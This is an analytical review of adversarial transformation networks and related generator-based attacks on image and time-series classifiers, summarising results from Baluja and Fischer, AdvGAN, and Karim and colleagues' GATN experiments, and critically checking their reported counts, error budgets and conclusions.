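### Perturbing or rebuilding the image

An ATN can produce its output in two ways. A perturbation ATN computes a change $G(x)$ and adds it to the image, giving $g(x) = \tanh(x + G(x))$. If its initial weights are small, training starts from small changes. An autoencoding ATN reconstructs the whole image from its own internal representation, and the output term pushes the reconstruction to be slightly wrong.

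In both versions, the tanh function keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1, the valid range for these images. It would not suit a z-normalised time series, which almost always contains values outside that range.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Baluja and Fischer trained five classifiers with accuracies between 98.5 and 99.1 per cent. The main classifier they attacked had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. They then trained ten autoencoding ATNs, one per target digit, for each combination of three designs and three values of $\beta$. The table shows the percentage of images to which the main classifier gave the target label, averaged over the ten ATNs and excluding images that already had that label.

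| ATN design | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 69.1 | 84.1 | 95.9 |
| Convolutional, then fully connected | 61.8 | 77.7 | 89.2 |
| Convolutional, then upsampling | 66.6 | 82.5 | 91.4 |

The ATN succeeded more often as $\beta$ fell, but the digits also became less faithful to the originals. At $\beta = 0.010$, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that the ATN could change so that it was classified as a 1, but they did find such cases at the two smaller values. The classifier had not changed, so the failure at $\beta = 0.010$ came from the weight in the loss and does not show that zeros are safe from attack.

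The reranking did its job. Among the successful examples, the original digit kept second place in 91.7 to 97.5 per cent of cases.

Because the loss penalises large changes but sets no limit on them, a success rate means little unless one also looks at the images. Baluja and Fischer gave 1,000 test digits to each of the ten ATNs of the upsampling design, with $\beta = 0.005$, and all ten succeeded on 283 of them. (If success with one target were independent of success with another, a rate of 82.5 per cent for the nine wrong targets would give only about 180, so some digits were probably much easier to attack than others.) When they chained the ATNs, feeding the output of each into the next, all ten succeeded on 741 digits, because each step faded the original further. By the ninth step most of the images were unrecognisable as digits, so they no longer had a correct label for the classifier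 to miss.

Baluja and Fischer gave the ATN the values of the classifier's last hidden layer as an extra input, but this made little difference to its success. At $\beta = 0.005$, the three designs succeeded on 81.4, 78.9 and 81.0 per cent of images. When Karim and colleagues adapted ATNs to time series, they used a gradient as the extra input and trained the ATN against a student network.

### Transfer between digit classifiers

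To measure transfer, Baluja and Fischer tested the same adversarial images on the four other classifiers. Classifier A has the same layers as the main one but started from different random weights, while B, C and D have other designs. They also trained a new ATN against three classifiers at once, using one output term for each. The table gives the percentage of images that received the target label, with an asterisk marking the classifiers used to train the ATN.

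| Trained against | β | Main | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.005 | 82.5* | 15.7 | 16.1 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Three classifiers | 0.005 | 93.6* | 34.7 | 88.1* | 82.7* | 64.1 |
| Three classifiers | 0.010 | 89.9* | 37.9 | 83.9* | 78.7* | 70.2 |

All three rows are for the design with convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. The 82.5 in the first row doesn't match the 77.7 reported earlier for that design. It matches the result for the upsampling design, so one of the original tables probably contains an error.

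When the attack was trained against only one classifier, it hardly transferred to others, not even to A. This may be partly because the adversarial images only just fooled the training classifier, so a second classifier with a slightly different boundary could still classify them correctly. FGSM's perturbations transferred much better from ResNet to FCN on time series, but that attack was untargeted.

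Training against three classifiers more than doubled the success rate on both unseen ones, A and D. Part of the gain may come from larger changes to the images. If the three output terms were added together, the input term counted for only a third as much as before. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, mentions averaging the networks' gradients, which would avoid this problem. But larger changes can't explain the whole gain. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.005, which also allows larger changes, raised success on all three training classifiers and reduced it on both unseen ones. This suggests that the extra freedom led the ATN to fit the training classifiers more closely.

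### Photographs

The second target was Inception ResNet v2, at the time a leading classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its top prediction was correct for about 80 per cent of photographs. Baluja and Fischer chose four target classes and trained 20 ATNs, each on about a tenth of the training images and all with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 unseen photographs that the classifier gave the target label.

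| ATN design | Parameters (millions) | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, Base-Deconv | 3.4 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 0.2 | 43.2 |
| Perturbation, Conv-FC | 233.7 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 85.6 |
| Autoencoding, Base-Deconv | 3.4 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Autoencoding, Resize-Conv | 3.8 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Autoencoding, Conv-Deconv | 12.8 | 56.6 | 75.0 | 87.3 | 79.1 |

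Base-Deconv starts with a copy of the classifier's first layers and then enlarges their output to full image size. Both versions use it, so they can be compared directly, and autoencoding did better for every target. Conv-FC ends in a fully connected layer with a separate output for each of the image's 268,203 values.

Both perturbation ATNs failed almost completely on volcano, which is odd because Baluja and Fischer had tuned $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the learning rate on that class alone. The classifier was not immune to attacks with this target, since all three autoencoding ATNs made it classify at least 87 per cent of the photographs as volcanoes. An experimenter who had tried only perturbation ATNs might have concluded that it was immune.

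The perturbation ATNs, unlike the other version, largely ignored their input and added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, usually at an edge or in a corner. With soccer ball as the target, the pattern looked like part of a ball. This comes close to a universal perturbation. It also qualifies the claim that ATNs produce unusually diverse adversarial examples, because much of the variety was between separately trained networks. *NAT* (2025), which proposes a way to make such attacks transfer better, reports that generator networks still often produce the same pattern whatever the image.

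Autoencoding ATNs altered each photograph individually, but they tended to smooth sharp edges, which they couldn't reproduce exactly. They placed much of the adversarial change around these edges, where the reconstruction error was already high. On a heartbeat trace, the same smoothing would blunt the tall, narrow peak of each beat, which a cardiologist might notice.

### AdvGAN and fixed limits

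Two projects published in 2018 addressed how realistic the changed image looks and how large the change may be, both of which the ATN loss leaves open. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which trains a generator to produce perturbations and a discriminator to tell perturbed images from real ones. The generator's loss has one term for reaching the target label, one for fooling the discriminator, and one that penalises the perturbation only when its L2 norm exceeds a chosen bound. On MNIST, with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, the full loss succeeded on 98.3 per cent of images. The rate was 91.1 per cent without the discriminator and 86.2 per cent with a plain L2 penalty similar to the ATN's, though that last version only approximates an ATN because it had no reranking function. In a separate test, people shown pairs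 of ImageNet-style photographs picked the adversarial one as more realistic 49.4 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. But the changes were limited to 0.01 per pixel value, and at that size they might have passed unnoticed even without a discriminator.

AdvGAN's black-box attack worked far better when the student network was also trained on perturbed inputs. Xiao and colleagues first trained a student to copy the target's outputs on ordinary images, then attacked the student. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the resulting images fooled the two targets 10.3 and 13.3 per cent of the time. They then alternated between training the generator and retraining the student on the target's outputs for the generator's latest images. This raised the success rates to 78.5 and 81.8 per cent.

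Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, criticised the ATN for having no fixed bound on the perturbation. Their generator's output $G(x)$ passes through a scaling step, which multiplies it by

$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|G(x)\|_p}\right),$$

so that its norm can never exceed the budget $\epsilon$. With a limit of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the targeted attack succeeded on 89.1 per cent of photographs, averaged over ten target classes, and took 0.28 milliseconds per image. One fixed perturbation per class, with the same limit, managed 52.0 per cent. Adapting the change to each image is therefore worth a good deal, which the perturbation ATNs had mostly failed to do. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator when training fixed perturbations and got worse results, so AdvGAN's gain from one may not carry over to other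 set-ups.

Generator networks no longer typically transfer as weakly as they did in 2017. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared untargeted attacks made on one convolutional network, with a limit of 16 on the same pixel scale. One generator, LTP, is trained to disrupt the network's internal features. Three other convolutional networks misclassified 98.4 to 99.8 per cent of its images, compared with 17.7 to 36.5 per cent for BIM. ViT, an image classifier of a very different design, misclassified 53.5 per cent of LTP's images and 7.5 per cent of BIM's. For a classifier hardened by training on adversarial examples, the rates were 41.1 per cent for LTP and 39.7 per cent for BIM. Since BIM transferred poorly elsewhere, the hardened classifier probably makes most of those errors without any attack.

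## The gradient adversarial transformation network on 42 time-series datasets

An ATN receives only the input it modifies. Karim and colleagues added a second input, the gradient of the target class's probability, and called the result a gradient adversarial transformation network (GATN). In 2019 they tested it on 42 UCR datasets against two classifiers, FCN and 1-NN DTW, with a white-box and a black-box attack on each. They published a journal version in 2021, but the counts below come from the 2019 version.

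### The gradient as a second input

Let $f_t(x)$ be the probability that a classifier assigns to the target class $t$ for the series $x$. The GATN computes the changed series as

$$\hat{x} = g(x, \tilde{x}), \qquad \tilde{x} = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x},$$

where $\tilde{x}$ has one value for each time step. Karim and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as $\partial x / \partial f_t$. Suppose that raising one reading by 0.1 raises the probability of the target class by 0.02. The gradient at that step is 0.2, but the printed fraction would give 5, and at a step with no influence on the classifier it would require dividing by zero. A backward pass through a network produces $\partial f_t / \partial x$, so this is almost certainly what the GATN received.

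Unlike FGSM, the GATN uses the size of the gradient as well as its signs. It also takes the series itself as input, and it learns from many series how to combine the two. Karim and colleagues expected the gradient to make the attack stronger and the changes to the series smaller. They report no run without the gradient, so its contribution is unknown.

A trained ATN no longer needs the classifier, but a GATN also takes a gradient as input, which must be computed for every series. Each attack therefore takes a forward and a backward pass through a classifier, then a forward pass through the GATN. FGSM needs only the passes through the classifier. Karim and colleagues say that FGSM, unlike the GATN, requires retraining to produce new adversarial examples, but FGSM has nothing to train. Since the GATN can't be faster than FGSM, any advantage it has must come from better perturbations.

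### Training a student network

In the white-box attack on FCN, the GATN takes its gradients from the target itself. In the other three settings it takes them from a student network, which copies the target. The student is a small convolutional network based on LeNet-5, an early design for reading handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers with 6 and 16 kernels, each followed by a pooling layer that shortens the series, and then three fully connected layers. The attack has six steps:

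1. Run the target once on every available series and record its outputs.
2. Train the student to reproduce these outputs.
3. Use the student to compute the class probabilities of each series and the gradient of the target class's probability.
4. Let the GATN turn the series and the gradient into a changed series.
5. Classify the changed series with the student, and adjust the GATN's weights to reduce the ATN loss described in the previous section.
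6. When training is complete, feed the changed series to the real target.

The loss for training the student has two parts:

$$L = \gamma\, H\big(\sigma(z_f/\tau),\, \sigma(z_s/\tau)\big) + (1-\gamma)\, H\big(y,\, \sigma(z_s)\big).$$

Here $z_f$ and $z_s$ are the raw class scores of the target and the student, and $y$ is the true label. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy $H$ is smallest when the student's probabilities equal those it should copy.

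The temperature $\tau$, which Karim and colleagues set to 10, makes the probabilities more even. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Divided by 10, they give 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. The order is the same, but the two lower-scoring classes now carry more weight in the loss, so the student also learns their order in the target's output.

The weight $\gamma$ is 0.5 in the white-box attack on 1-NN DTW, so the student learns equally from the target's probabilities and the true labels. In the black-box attacks, $\gamma$ is 1, which removes the true labels from the loss. The target also returns only a label in these attacks, so there are no class scores to soften. The student treats this label as having a probability of 1, so the distillation amounts to ordinary training on the target's labels.

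The student learns only from unmodified series. Xiao and colleagues had made their black-box attack on image classifiers far more successful by retraining the student on perturbed inputs, so a black-box attacker who queried the time-series classifiers again during the attack might find more adversarial examples than Karim and colleagues did. *Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders*, a 2021 extension of the GATN, kept the distilled student and combined the GATN with adversarial autoencoders to attack classifiers of multivariate series.

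### Class probabilities for 1-NN DTW

A nearest-neighbour classifier outputs a label without probabilities. For the white-box attack, Karim and colleagues therefore computed probabilities from the distances, using an algorithm they call Soft-1NN. For each class $c$, it finds the distance $d_c$ to the nearest training series of that class, then applies softmax to the negated distances:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{-d_c}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}.$$

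Suppose a new heartbeat has DTW distances of 2, 4 and 5 to the stored normal heartbeats, and 3 and 3.5 to the abnormal ones. The nearest distances are 2 for normal and 3 for abnormal. Since $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$, the probabilities are 0.135/0.185 ≈ 0.73 for normal and 0.050/0.185 ≈ 0.27 for abnormal. The class with the smallest distance always gets the highest probability, so the label is the same as before.

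These numbers do not estimate how often the classifier is right. They depend only on the difference between the distances, so distances of 20 and 21 would also give 0.73 and 0.27. They also change with the sampling rate. Recording the same heartbeat at four times as many steps would roughly double the distances, to 4 and 6, and raise the first probability to 0.88. With a temperature of 10, the original distances of 2 and 3 give the student nearly equal targets of 0.52 and 0.48.

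The method also does not work for classifiers that use a majority vote among several neighbours. If the nearest series is normal at distance 2 and the next two are abnormal at 2.1 and 2.2, a vote among three neighbours gives "abnormal", while Soft-1NN still ranks "normal" higher.

Karim and colleagues used a student on the grounds that 1-NN DTW has no usable gradient. Its new probabilities do have one, although its labels don't. In the earlier worked example, $Q = (0, 3, 1, 0)$ had a DTW distance of 1 from $C = (0, 0, 3, 0)$, and all of it came from pairing the third value of $Q$ with the last value of $C$. Raising that third value from 1 to 1.1 raises the distance from 1 to 1.1, while tiny changes to the other values of $Q$ have almost no effect. The gradient of the distance with respect to $Q$ is therefore (0, 0, 1, 0).

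An attacker who had the stored training series could compute such gradients and attack the probabilities directly. The only earlier attack that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found also used a soft version of a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW. The white-box attack through a student is therefore probably weaker than a direct one, so a low count against 1-NN DTW is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

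### Data, settings and counting

The 42 datasets are the archive's sensor recordings, electrocardiograms, eye-movement signals and blood-flow measurements, which Karim and colleagues chose because attacks on them could be a security concern. They trained both targets on each dataset's training set and gave the attacker only the test set, which they split into two halves with the same mix of classes. They trained the student and the GATN on only the first half.

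The target was always class 1, and the reranking parameter $\alpha$ was always 1.5. The paper tested $\beta$, which weights the penalty for changing the series, at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, but doesn't list the value used for each published count. If the best of the five was chosen for each dataset using the same series that were then counted, the counts somewhat overstate the attack's success.

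A series counts as an adversarial example only if the target classifier labelled it correctly before the attack and mislabels it afterwards. Any wrong label qualifies, so the count is untargeted, although the training targets class 1.

The fixed target also limits the number of successful attacks. For a series already labelled class 1, the loss rewards the GATN for keeping that label. In a dataset with two equally common classes, about half of the series are therefore not really attacked, and a success rate near 50 per cent may be close to the highest possible. The limit isn't strict, because a perturbation can push a series out of class 1 by accident, and it differs for datasets with unequal classes.

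Karim and colleagues ran no control with random noise of the same size, which matters most where the attack found few adversarial examples. The black-box attack on FCN found five or fewer in 15 of the 42 datasets, and in four of those it found only one. They conclude that all 42 datasets were susceptible, but a single changed label could also come from a series very close to the boundary between two classes.

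### Which series the published counts include

The appendix tables count adversarial examples made from series that the GATN trained on. Karim and colleagues state that they computed these counts on the first half of the test set, and the instructions published with their code confirm this, using the term "train time adversaries". The counts show what an attacker can do to files they already have, since they could train a GATN on those same files, but not how well a trained GATN works on a new recording.

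Converting the counts to rates requires the size of each half, which for a few datasets depends on the version of the archive. Karim and colleagues cite the 2018 release, and some of their datasets, such as Fungi and DodgerLoopDay, exist only there. That release also swapped the training and test sets of fourteen older datasets, including FordA and FordB. Yet the white-box attack on FCN found 868 adversarial examples in half of the FordB test set, more than the 810 series in the whole test set after the swap. The count is possible with the test set from before the swap, which had 3,636 series, or 1,818 in each half.

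The same reasoning applies to FordA, where the count of 796 is more than half of the new test set of 1,320 but well under half of the old one of 3,601. Karim and colleagues probably used an early copy of the 2018 release, made before the swap, since their instructions mention 125 datasets and the final release has 128. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the 2015 archive, so both groups attacked the same FordA and FordB test series.

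### Results of the four attacks

The table gives the number of adversarial examples in the first half of each of six test sets, with the percentage of all series in that half in brackets. The percentages include series that the target misclassified before the attack in the total, so even a perfect attack would stay below 100 per cent. Wafer contains sensor readings from computer chip manufacturing, and StarLightCurves contains measurements of the brightness of stars.

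| Dataset | Series in the half | FCN, white-box | FCN, black-box | 1-NN DTW, white-box | 1-NN DTW, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | 3,082 | 2,805 (91.0) | 543 (17.6) | 1,295 (42.0) | 1,843 (59.8) |
| FordA | about 1,800 | 796 (44.2) | 103 (5.7) | 247 (13.7) | 249 (13.8) |
| FordB | 1,818 | 868 (47.7) | 761 (41.9) | 223 (12.3) | 238 (13.1) |
| StarLightCurves | 4,118 | 899 (21.8) | 577 (14.0) | 591 (14.4) | 752 (18.3) |
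| ECG5000 | 2,250 | 206 (9.2) | 25 (1.1) | 102 (4.5) | 108 (4.8) |
| ItalyPowerDemand | about 514 | 182 (35.4) | 41 (8.0) | 152 (29.5) | 206 (40.0) |

StarLightCurves has the second-highest white-box count against FCN in this table, but its rate is well below those for FordA, FordB and ItalyPowerDemand. Using a fixed target class limits the rate to about one half on FordA and FordB. Their white-box rates against FCN are close to that limit, so the attack may have changed the label of nearly every series it was trained to change.

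Across all 42 datasets, the white-box attack on FCN found 12,550 adversarial examples, about twice as many as either attack on 1-NN DTW. Its results differed significantly from those of each of the other three attacks (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p < 10⁻⁵). Karim and colleagues attribute the higher count to the attack's direct use of FCN's gradients.

Against 1-NN DTW, the white-box attack found 6,449 adversarial examples and the black-box attack 6,589, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.19). The white-box student could also learn from class probabilities and true labels, but this brought no measurable gain, perhaps partly because a temperature of 10 produced near-ties.

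Some of the counts depend heavily on the particular run. Against FCN, the black-box attack beat the white-box attack on five datasets. For example, it produced 787 adversarial examples to the white-box attack's 606 on FreezerSmallTrain, and 24 to 12 on EOGVerticalSignal. A white-box attacker could always ignore the extra information and use a student, so a well-run white-box attack should never do worse. These differences must come from how the GATN was trained or from chance variation between runs.

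In another example, the white-box attack on 1-NN DTW found 760 adversarial examples in NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax1 and 759 in NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax2, a related electrocardiogram dataset. The black-box attack found 758 in the first but only 69 in the second. The mean squared error between the original and changed series in the black-box attack was 0.101 for the first dataset and 0.002 for the second. The GATN had hardly changed the second dataset's series, so the low count is weak evidence that the classifier is robust. Karim and colleagues suggest using the number of adversarial examples to measure a classifier's robustness, but these cases show that the number also depends on how well the attacker tuned the attack.

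### Is FCN more or less vulnerable to black-box attacks?

Karim and colleagues contradict themselves about black-box attacks on FCN. They first write that these attacks produced more adversarial examples than either attack on 1-NN DTW, and that a Wilcoxon test confirms this. A few sentences later, they write that FCN had the fewest adversarial examples after black-box attacks.

Their tables support the second statement. The black-box attack on FCN found 4,274 adversarial examples in total, the fewest of the four attacks. A few large datasets dominate these totals, so comparing the attacks dataset by dataset is more informative.

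| Black-box attack on FCN compared with | Fewer adversarial examples | More | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack on 1-NN DTW | 32 datasets | 7 | 3 |
| White-box attack on 1-NN DTW | 32 datasets | 8 | 2 |

The Wilcoxon test finds a significant difference in both comparisons (p ≈ 0.0007), but the p-value does not give the direction of the difference. The counts show that the direction is the opposite of the one claimed in the first passage.

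This doesn't prove that FCN resists black-box attacks better than 1-NN DTW. The GATN changed the series less in the black-box attack on FCN, with a significantly lower mean squared error than in either attack on 1-NN DTW (p = 0.02 for black-box and 0.003 for white-box). Smaller changes would normally fool a classifier less often. The students may also have copied FCN less accurately than 1-NN DTW. Karim and colleagues don't report how often each student agreed with its target, so we can't distinguish a poor student from a robust target in these results.

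The black-box attack's results varied widely, even between two datasets of engine noise, FordA and FordB. On FordB, it found 761 adversarial examples against FCN and 238 against 1-NN DTW, but on FordA it found 103 against FCN and 249 against 1-NN DTW.

The paper's overall conclusion that FCN is more prone to attack than 1-NN DTW therefore holds only for the white-box attacks. Even that comparison is unequal, because the attacker used FCN's own gradients but had to use a student model's gradients for 1-NN DTW.

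### Results on the unseen half

The second half of each test set tests whether a trained ATN can attack new inputs at once, which is the method's main intended advantage. Karim and colleagues show these results only in a chart and describe the ranking in the text. The white-box attack on FCN again found the most adversarial examples. The two attacks on 1-NN DTW came next, with similar numbers, and the black-box attack on FCN found the fewest.

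The attacks rank in the same order as on the first half, so the GATN did learn something that carries over to new series. But neither the text nor the appendix gives counts or rates for the second half. The order could stay the same whether the number of adversarial examples dropped from 900 to 800 or from 900 to 200.

The choice of $\beta$ makes the two halves even harder to compare. According to the published instructions, the code keeps only the GATN trained with the last value of $\beta$, and only this one can be run on the unseen half. If the code tried the values in the order the paper lists them, the last was 0.00001, which barely penalizes changes to the series. Each count in the appendix could come from a GATN trained with any of the five values, so the results on the two halves may come from different attacks.

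### Converting squared error into a budget

To compare the GATN with FGSM and BIM, which had a budget of 0.1 per time step, one has to convert its mean squared error (MSE) into a change per step. The square root of the MSE gives the typical change per step, and for a series with $T$ steps it limits the largest change from both sides:

$$\sqrt{\text{MSE}} \;\le\; \max_t |\delta_t| \;\le\; \sqrt{T \cdot \text{MSE}}.$$

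The largest change equals the lower limit if every step changes by the same amount, and the upper limit if only one step changes.

In the white-box attack on FCN, the MSE for Wafer was 0.42, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.65 standard deviations in a z-normalised series. In a series with this error, at least one of the 152 readings must have changed by 0.65 or more, and a single reading could have changed by about 8 if the others stayed the same. Multiplying every value by 0.35 would produce the same error and requires no knowledge of the classifier.

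Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' limit of $\epsilon = 0.1$ means that the MSE cannot exceed 0.1² = 0.01. Karim and colleagues report 168 MSE values, one for each of four attacks on 42 datasets, and only three are 0.01 or lower. In the other 165, the average change was larger than that limit. The MSE averages 0.117 over the 42 datasets, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.34, even for the black-box attack on FCN, whose perturbations Karim and colleagues call indiscernible.

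These averages include series whose labels the attack did not change. In three of the four attacks on the Trace dataset, the GATN found no adversarial example, but the tables give an MSE for each. The successful perturbations may have been larger or smaller than the average.

The next table compares the white-box GATN with the white-box results for BIM that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published. If an attack lowers accuracy by 40 points, it has changed the classification of at least 40 per cent of the series from right to wrong, so the loss of accuracy is roughly comparable with the GATN's rate.

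| Dataset | BIM on ResNet, loss of accuracy (points) | Largest possible change per step | GATN on FCN, rate (per cent) | Typical change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | 92.5 | 0.1 | 91.0 | 0.65 |
| FordB | 76.8 | 0.1 | 47.7 | 0.34 |
| ECG5000 | 57.1 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| StarLightCurves | 39.5 | 0.1 | 21.8 | 0.04 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 4.3 | 0.1 | 35.4 | 0.46 |

On Wafer, the two attacks were about equally effective, but the GATN's typical change was more than six times the largest change BIM was allowed to make. On FordB and ECG5000, the GATN changed the series more than BIM did but fooled the classifier less often. On StarLightCurves, one of the three cases with a very small error, the GATN also fooled the classifier less often, but it changed the series less.

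The comparison somewhat favors BIM. BIM attacked a different network, computed new gradients for each series at every iteration and could target any wrong label, while the GATN produced its change in one pass and targeted class 1. Running BIM on the same FCN models, with its budget set to give the same MSE, would show how much of the gap comes from the attack itself.

### What the larger budget buys on ItalyPowerDemand

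ItalyPowerDemand was one of the hardest datasets for BIM, and it is the only one in the table where the GATN did better than BIM. The white-box GATN switched 35.4 per cent of the series from correctly to incorrectly classified, with a typical change of 0.46. The attacks on 1-NN DTW reached 29.5 and 40.0 per cent, with typical changes of 0.40 and 0.38.

The budget probably explains most of this difference. FGSM and BIM needed a budget of 0.3 on the one series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted, and the typical change was larger than that in all three GATN attacks with high success rates. In the black-box attack on FCN, the typical change was 0.28, and the attack succeeded on only 8.0 per cent of the series. Perturbations that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made for ResNet did almost as well against FCN, lowering its accuracy by 6.5 points without changing any value by more than 0.1.

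The classifier's resistance at 0.1 therefore doesn't extend to changes four times as large. But the larger changes make it less certain that the new labels are mistakes. Each series covers 24 hours of one day. If a day's demand has a standard deviation of 1,000 megawatts, a change of 0.46 shifts a typical hour by 460 megawatts. A real summer day might differ from a real winter day by no more than that in many hours. Karim and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge whether the original labels still fitted the changed series.

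## Datasets on which no adversarial example was found

Trace is a UCR dataset of simulated instrument readings from a nuclear power plant. Its 100 test series have 275 time steps each and fall into four classes. The classes are easy to tell apart, and the ResNet and FCN that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained both labelled every test series correctly. Karim and colleagues used half of the test set to train their GATNs, networks that take a series and a gradient and output an altered series. Three of their four attacks found no adversarial example when the target was class 1. They then repeated the attacks with class 2 as the target. The last column gives the root mean squared error for target class 1.

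| Attack | Adversarial examples, target class 1 | Adversarial examples, target class 2 | Typical change per step, target class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN DTW, black-box | 0 | 9 | 0.37 |
| 1-NN DTW, white-box | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| FCN, black-box | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| FCN, white-box | 1 | 37 | 0.34 |

If the four classes are equally common, about 37 of the 50 series lie outside class 2, so the white-box attack on FCN changed the label of nearly every series it was trained to change. When the target was class 1, the attack changed the label of one series.

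Karim and colleagues claim in their abstract that both classifiers were susceptible on all 42 datasets. Their full tables, which use target class 1, show no adversarial example for 1-NN DTW on Trace. The claim holds only if the class 2 results, which they mention in the text as an illustration, are included. For FCN with target class 1, the claim depends on a single series.

An attacker who would accept any wrong label could train one GATN for each class and keep whichever worked. Karim and colleagues give results for two of Trace's four classes and for only one class in each of the other 41 datasets, so the method could probably find more adversarial examples than they counted.

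### Eighteen multivariate datasets

Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, applied the same method to series with several channels. Their 18 datasets have 2 to 28 channels, 8 to 1,751 time steps and 2 to 26 classes. They kept the student network, the reranking parameter of 1.5 and the five values of $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for changing the series. They always targeted class 0, the first in their numbering. For 1-NN DTW, they computed a separate DTW distance in each channel and added them.

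The table gives the number of adversarial examples in six of the datasets and in all 18 together.

| Dataset | Test series | Classes | 1-NN DTW, black-box | 1-NN DTW, white-box | FCN, black-box | FCN, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits | 3,498 | 10 | 293 | 123 | 129 | 850 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 1,436 | 20 | 202 | 203 | 9 | 706 |
| JapaneseVowels | 370 | 9 | 28 | 33 | 17 | 224 |
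| ArticularyWordRecognition | 300 | 25 | 8 | 18 | 4 | 223 |
| Cricket | 72 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| AtrialFibrillation | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All 18 | 10,724 | | 1,015 | 858 | 245 | 3,018 |

The attacks rank much as they did on univariate data, with the white-box attack on FCN far ahead and the black-box attack on FCN last. Harford and colleagues conclude that 1-NN DTW is more robust than FCN, but this again holds only for the white-box attacks.

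The paper's statement that the counts come from one half of each test set can't be true of every count. ArticularyWordRecognition has 300 test series, so half of them could yield at most 150 adversarial examples, but the table lists 223. The white-box counts against FCN are also too high for JapaneseVowels and for UWaveGestureLibrary, which has 166 adversarial examples and 320 test series. All the counts would be possible with the full test sets, so each zero could come from either half the test set or all of it.

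Only two of the 72 attack results included no adversarial examples. These were the black-box attack on 1-NN DTW for Cricket, a dataset of umpires' hand signals, and the white-box attack on 1-NN DTW for AtrialFibrillation, a dataset of two-channel electrocardiograms. Every classifier had at least one adversarial example on every dataset in either the black-box or the white-box setting, though 1-NN DTW on Cricket had only a single series.

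Changing the target class from 0 to 1 also increased the number of adversarial examples found on AtrialFibrillation. Against 1-NN DTW, the black-box count rose from 2 to 5 and the white-box count from 0 to 2. Against FCN, the black-box count rose from 1 to 3 and the white-box count from 1 to 13.

### The black-box success against FCN on Cricket

The black-box attack on FCN found one adversarial example in Cricket, with an MSE of 3.05. The next largest of the 72 errors was 0.86, and the other three attacks on Cricket had errors between 0.01 and 0.08.

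Harford and colleagues don't describe how they scaled the data. If each channel had a variance of 1, replacing every value with the channel's mean would give an MSE of 1, and swapping the series for an unrelated one would give about 2. An MSE of 3.05 would then mean that the changed series was less like the original than an unrelated series is. A person would have no reason to expect the original label to still apply, so the classifier would hardly be wrong to assign a new one.

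The MSE of 3.05 may not describe the one successful series. The tables also give an MSE for attacks that found no adversarial example, so the figure is probably an average over every series the GATN changed. The successful perturbation could have been much smaller.

The mean MSE over the 18 datasets is 0.23 for the black-box attack on FCN, compared with 0.12 and 0.14 for the two attacks on 1-NN DTW, although Harford and colleagues write that the average was lower for FCN. Without the outlier, Cricket, the mean for FCN falls to 0.06. Their Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so one extreme value has little effect on it.

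### Possible causes of a zero

One possible cause is that some series were already in the target class. If the classes are equally common, this applies to a quarter of the series in Trace, a third in AtrialFibrillation and a twelfth in Cricket. That still leaves about 37 series to attack in Trace, so this can't explain the zeros by itself.

The target class may also lie far from the others. Karim and colleagues point out that adversarial examples are easier to make between similar classes. Class 1 in Trace could be far from the other classes, but the dataset as a whole is easy to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that, with changes of at most 0.1 per step, FGSM lowered ResNet's accuracy from 100 to 58 per cent and BIM to 52. The same perturbed series, made without FCN's gradients, lowered FCN's accuracy from 100 to 47 and 52 per cent respectively. About half of the series were therefore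 within 0.1 of a boundary in those two networks, while the GATN's typical change on Trace was about three times as large. FGSM and BIM could move a series across whichever boundary was nearest, but the GATN had to move it into class 1.

Distance between classes makes 1-NN DTW harder to attack, but not impossible. An attacker who has one training series from class 1 can move the input towards it in a straight line until the two are identical. Their DTW distance is then zero and the classifier outputs class 1, so the label must change somewhere along the line. The change to the input may be so large that the original label no longer fits. But Karim and colleagues set no limit on the size of a change, so a zero in their tables means only that the GATN didn't find an adversarial example, not that none exists.

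A poor student network is another possible cause, since three of the four attacks rely on a student network. The white-box attack on FCN doesn't use one, yet with target class 1 it still found only one adversarial example in Trace, so a poor student can't fully explain the result on Trace.

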